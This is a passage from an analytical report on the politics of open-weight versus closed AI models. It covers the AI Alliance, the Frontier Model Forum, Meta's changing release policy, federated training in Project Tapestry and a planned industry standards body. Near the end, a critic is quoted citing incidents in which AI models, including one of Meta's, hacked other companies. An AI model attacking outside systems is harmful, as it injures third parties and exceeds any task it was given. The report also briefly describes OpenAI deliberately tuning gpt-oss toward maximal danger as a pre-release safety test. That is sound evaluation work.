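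Anthropic did not sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei had to deny wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect his business. In his reply to the letter, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little for security, because legitimate American companies were not the ones most likely to misuse them. He asked instead for limits on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

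The last of these raises the same difficulty as OpenAI's 2024 proposal. Amodei himself wrote that it is very hard to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, so a strict test could keep the most capable open models off the market without a ban. He said testing should settle whether developers can reduce the risk, and pointed to research on making open weights safer. If that research succeeded, his proposal would be much less restrictive.

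Neither the Alliance nor the Forum signed, although other non-profits, such as the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, did. The Alliance's absence is surprising because it had asked for much the same things a year earlier.

By autumn many members of Congress wanted more open models, as long as they were American. In September The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They had also examined whether American businesses had to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies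 Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

The chairs concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. They compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast, since people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counted 12 recommendations. The chairs wanted an American open-weight initiative and a way to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

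They shared the worry that people can strip the safeguards from public weights, yet they wanted more weights made public, so their position doesn't fit either side of the 2023 dispute. DoorDash, one of the three companies whose use of Chinese models they investigated, had signed the July letter.

### Where the positions followed group lines

The table compares the positions of the Alliance and its two founders with those of the Forum's four founders. It groups companies by founding membership because Meta, an Alliance founder, joined the Forum in May 2024. A dash means that the filings and letters above give no position for that actor.

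| Actor | NTIA study, 2024 | SB 1047, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Open-weights letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alliance | Rules based on marginal risk | Opposed | – | Not a signatory |
| IBM | Preserve open innovation | – | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Minimise restrictions | Opposed | Refused | Signed |
| Google | Weigh benefits and risks | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Support open source, address risks | – | Signed | Signed |
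| OpenAI | Test the costliest models, open or closed | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | – | Cautiously in favour | Signed | Did not sign |

The NTIA comments come closest to the two-camp account, but they differed only in emphasis, with IBM and Meta putting more weight on the benefits of openness and OpenAI more on testing. Meta was alone in its position in 2025, as Anthropic was in 2026. Axios attributed the 2026 split to the companies' business models, since chip makers gain from every additional model while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their own. That cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI signed and Anthropic didn't.

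None of the Forum's founders asked for a ban on open models in these documents, which record what companies were willing to ask for in public. That counts against the strongest form of LeCun's accusation, but private lobbying can differ from public statements. In June 2023, while OpenAI's chief executive was touring the world calling for AI regulation, *Time* published documents in which the company had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. A company that wanted to hamper open models could likewise praise them in a filing and argue in meetings for tests that few could pass.

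## Which groups the companies joined and which models they released after 2023

Meta and Amazon joined the Forum on 20 May 2024, less than six months after Meta launched the Alliance. Meta stayed in the Alliance, so from then on one of the open camp's two leaders belonged to both groups.

### Meta in the Forum

In its announcement, the Frontier Model Forum said both companies had shown that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in development. The Forum had no rule about releasing weights, so Meta could join without changing its release policy.

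Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's reasons in the Forum's press release. He said Meta was committed to a "safer and open AI ecosystem" and that the Forum would let it continue this work with industry partners, mainly by sharing best practices. The Forum would hardly have published a statement promoting openness if its purpose was to oppose open models. Meta may also have wanted a say in the safety standards its competitors were writing, though Clegg didn't mention this.

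The Frontier Model Forum lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its six members. All six have a seat on the board, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The report divides the Forum's work into four streams, which cover the risks of AI in biology, the risks of AI in cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement on sharing information, which its February 2026 update describes as information about threats and vulnerabilities.

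On 23 July 2024, two months after joining the Frontier Model Forum, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. That version was the most powerful model Meta had released, so joining the Forum had evidently not made the company more cautious.

### Meta's changes of policy

Mark Zuckerberg published his open letter in favour of open-source AI on the same day. He wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). He also argued that Meta lost little revenue by giving its models away, because it did not depend on selling access to them. But on a podcast that year he said that if AI's capabilities changed significantly, it might no longer be safe to release models openly.

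At the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg published a blog post about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every domain. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta had released the weights of Llama 4 that April, but Zuckerberg was unhappy with the model and had set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *The New York Times* reported that executives there were discussing a closed model.

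The division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta put the model into its AI assistant and offered selected developers a private preview of an API. It did not publish the weights, so its best model was now closed, much like those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Four months later, on 10 August, Meta changed direction again and released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. It released them under Apache, a standard open-source licence without the restrictions that critics had objected to in Llama's. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta had distilled the Glimmer models from Muse Spark, which remained proprietary. Meta also said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

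Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the release, opposing the control of powerful AI by a few companies. He complained that most other labs were building AI for companies and governments, and that if they led, the balance of power would favour institutions over individuals. The essay also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to act against distillation on a large scale. Meta and Anthropic therefore disagreed publicly about an important policy while both sat on the Forum's board.

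The essay revived the story of two opposing sides. In PBS News Hour's *What Meta's open-source model means for the future of AI* (2026), Mike Isaac of *The New York Times* set Meta against OpenAI and Anthropic. He said both companies say they love open-source software but argue that AI is more powerful than any earlier kind of program and could do great harm in the wrong hands, a view he attributed to Anthropic in particular. Isaac believed that Zuckerberg was sincere about wide access, but added that Meta was "very behind" and that free models were a way to catch up. He mentioned neither the Alliance nor the Forum, and he did not list Google among the closed companies, as every reporter had in 2023.

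Some critics rejected Zuckerberg's argument altogether. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter, and called for a pause in advanced AI development. His objection applies to closed models too. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but he wanted as much competition as possible and said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones.

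### Open models from the Forum's founders

Three of the Forum's four founders have released open-weight language models. Microsoft released the small model Phi-1.5 in September 2023, before the Alliance existed. Google followed in February 2024 with Gemma, which it built from the same research as its closed Gemini models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model.

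The table compares one release from each company with a stronger closed model the company sold at about the same time. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Company | Open-weight model | Parameters (largest version) | Comparison with a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma, February 2024 | 7 billion | 64.3% on MMLU; Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4, December 2024 | 14 billion | 84.8% on MMLU; OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Microsoft sold, scored 88.1% |
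| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | 117 billion | Close to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, but weaker than GPT-5, which came out two days later |
| Anthropic | None | – | – |

Phi-4 trailed GPT-4o by more on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, than on MMLU. It answered about 3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with about 39% for GPT-4o, though it did better than GPT-4o on some tests of mathematics and science. A small model can learn to reason well about a given problem, but it has less room to store facts.

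All three companies kept their best models closed. This makes commercial sense, because a free small model attracts developers without taking many sales from the flagship. It also makes sense if a company thinks only its strongest models are too dangerous to release, so we can't infer from the pattern which motive mattered more. Muse Glimmer is also a small open model distilled from a large private one, so in August 2026 Meta was doing roughly what Google had done for two years. If Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it will have gone further than any of the Forum's founders.

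In 2024, OpenAI proposed to the US government that tests of open-weight models should allow for malicious changes, and it applied this policy to gpt-oss. Before releasing the models, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. A developer can therefore run such a test and still release a model, at least when the model is much less capable than the leading ones.

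IBM has been more consistent than Meta in releasing its own models openly, but it also sells other companies' closed ones. In August 2026 IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI to deploy AI in large organisations, which includes joint sales and products for banks, governments, telecommunications companies and retailers. IBM's commitment to openness seems to cover what it builds itself, without stopping it from selling closed models that its customers want.

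By then the best open-weight models came mainly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which had not helped found either group. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that on 1 September the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. Mozilla also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

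### The Alliance since 2025

Meta's part in running the AI Alliance has become unclear. In June 2025 the Alliance named IBM's Anthony Annunziata as a co-chair of its two boards but did not name Meta's co-chair. In April 2026 its *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside Meta's seats. By August the Alliance had removed those seats and listed Annunziata as chairman. At the end of November it listed five members on the board of its research and education body, none of them from IBM or Meta. IBM still contributed staff, since the head of the Alliance's European work was based at IBM's Zurich laboratory.

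Meta reorganised its AI division in 2025 and many people left, so its seat may have been empty because it had nobody to send rather than because it had lost interest. The AI Alliance still names Meta among its more than 200 member organisations.

On the same page, which recruits paying members for its trade association, the Alliance warns that regulation could block open-source models and that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded", without saying who the other side is. This is the clearest sign that the Alliance itself thinks in terms of camps. The other side may be the leading closed developers, but one of the Alliance's best-known members sits with them on the Forum's board. The association plans to spend members' fees on a publicity campaign, briefings for Congress and a policy framework for AI modelled on the one the US government wrote for online commerce in the 1990s.

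The Alliance's technical work has been more modest. Its members have built SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry, and run an initiative to help companies find data they can use under European law. The Alliance set a 2026 target of more than $100 million in funding for open data, models and agents.

### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance launched its most ambitious plan, Project Tapestry, in April 2026. Institutions in many countries are to train one large open model together, and each can then adapt it for itself. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, promotes the plan as the Alliance's chief science advisor. He argues that open weights are not enough, because most of the world can only download what a few companies have already decided to build. Widder and colleagues made much the same criticism of Meta in 2023, when LeCun was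 its chief AI scientist.

Developers normally train a large model by collecting the data in one place and running the training on thousands of closely connected chips. Tapestry uses federated training, in which the data stay with their owners. In its simplest form this works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends every site a copy of the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy for a while on its own data, which changes the weights.
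3. Each site sends back its new weights, but none of its data.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, usually giving more influence to sites that trained on more data, and sends out the result.
5. The sites repeat the process until the model stops improving.

With two sites, the averaged weights are (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) / (n₁ + n₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights from each site and n₁ and n₂ are the amounts of data. If an Indian site trains on twice as much text as an Australian one, its weights count twice as much.

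It is difficult to decide how often to merge the copies. Frequent merging means sending very large files around the world, but copies that train alone for too long can become so different that their average may be worse than any of them. Federated training also doesn't guarantee privacy, because models memorise some of their training text, and somebody who has the weights can occasionally extract it.

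The first results from the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* came on 1 September 2026, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The project's page says that halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its partner. The system coped with broken connections because each site carried on with the latest update it had.

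In one experiment, training a model further on material from a particular culture did not work as the researchers had hoped. The model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. The result bears on LeCun's case for Tapestry, which rests partly on cultural diversity. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech conference that culture and democracy would be "in big trouble" without a variety of AI assistants built on an open model.

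So far Tapestry has shown that institutions in different countries can train a model together, but it is still a long way from producing a frontier model. The Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to start a frontier-scale effort in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the computing power, data and money. The consortium includes the Indian company BharatGen, Monash University and the start-up Flower Labs, but not IBM or Meta.

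### New groups

In September 2026 three of the Forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were planning an AI standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the work, which was based on an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

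*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. Critics of self-regulation include Clegg, who has since left Meta.

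This plan fits the two-camp account better than the Forum did. Its three companies are the ones LeCun accused of lobbying in 2023, and in the summer of 2026 he was still saying that companies like Anthropic wanted to make open source illegal. The plan's standards, like the tests that OpenAI and Amodei had proposed, could also be harder on open-weight models. But the reports mention no rule about open weights, and two of the three companies have published some open-weight models. Microsoft, a Forum founder, is not among the three, so if this is a closed camp, it is smaller than the Forum.

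The Agentic AI Foundation includes companies from both camps. The Linux Foundation, a founding member of the Alliance, set it up in December 2025 to look after open-source tools for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded it and provided its first projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside data and software. Google and Microsoft backed the foundation from the start, and IBM also joined. Deutscher (2026) reported in October, in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, that the foundation had continued to grow.

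Anthropic can give away a protocol at little risk to its business, since a common standard makes Claude more useful to its customers. Publishing Claude's weights would be riskier. A company can therefore support open-source software and still offer closed models, as most large developers do.

### What could explain Meta's choices

Meta belonged to both groups from May 2024. During that time it released its largest model openly, kept its next flagship closed, and then promised to open a later version. Its policy changed while its memberships stayed the same, so the memberships can't have determined the policy. Google and OpenAI also began to release open-weight models without leaving the Forum.

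Meta's change of course is harder to explain. In 2025 Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason for caution, but in 2026 Meta promised to open a newer version of the model it had kept closed. If danger grows with capability, that is odd unless Meta had found better safeguards in the meantime. Isaac's explanation is that Meta opens its models because it is behind, but it was also behind in 2025, when it was moving towards closed models. Competition from China may explain the change, since Zuckerberg's essay presents American open models as the answer to Chinese ones.

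Individuals may have mattered as much as strategy. LeCun recalled at VivaTech that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to release Llama 2, with him and the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, arguing strongly in favour, until Zuckerberg decided to release it. LeCun has a stake in this account, but if it is accurate, different leaders could have kept Llama 2 closed, and Meta would have had a much weaker claim to lead an alliance for open AI.
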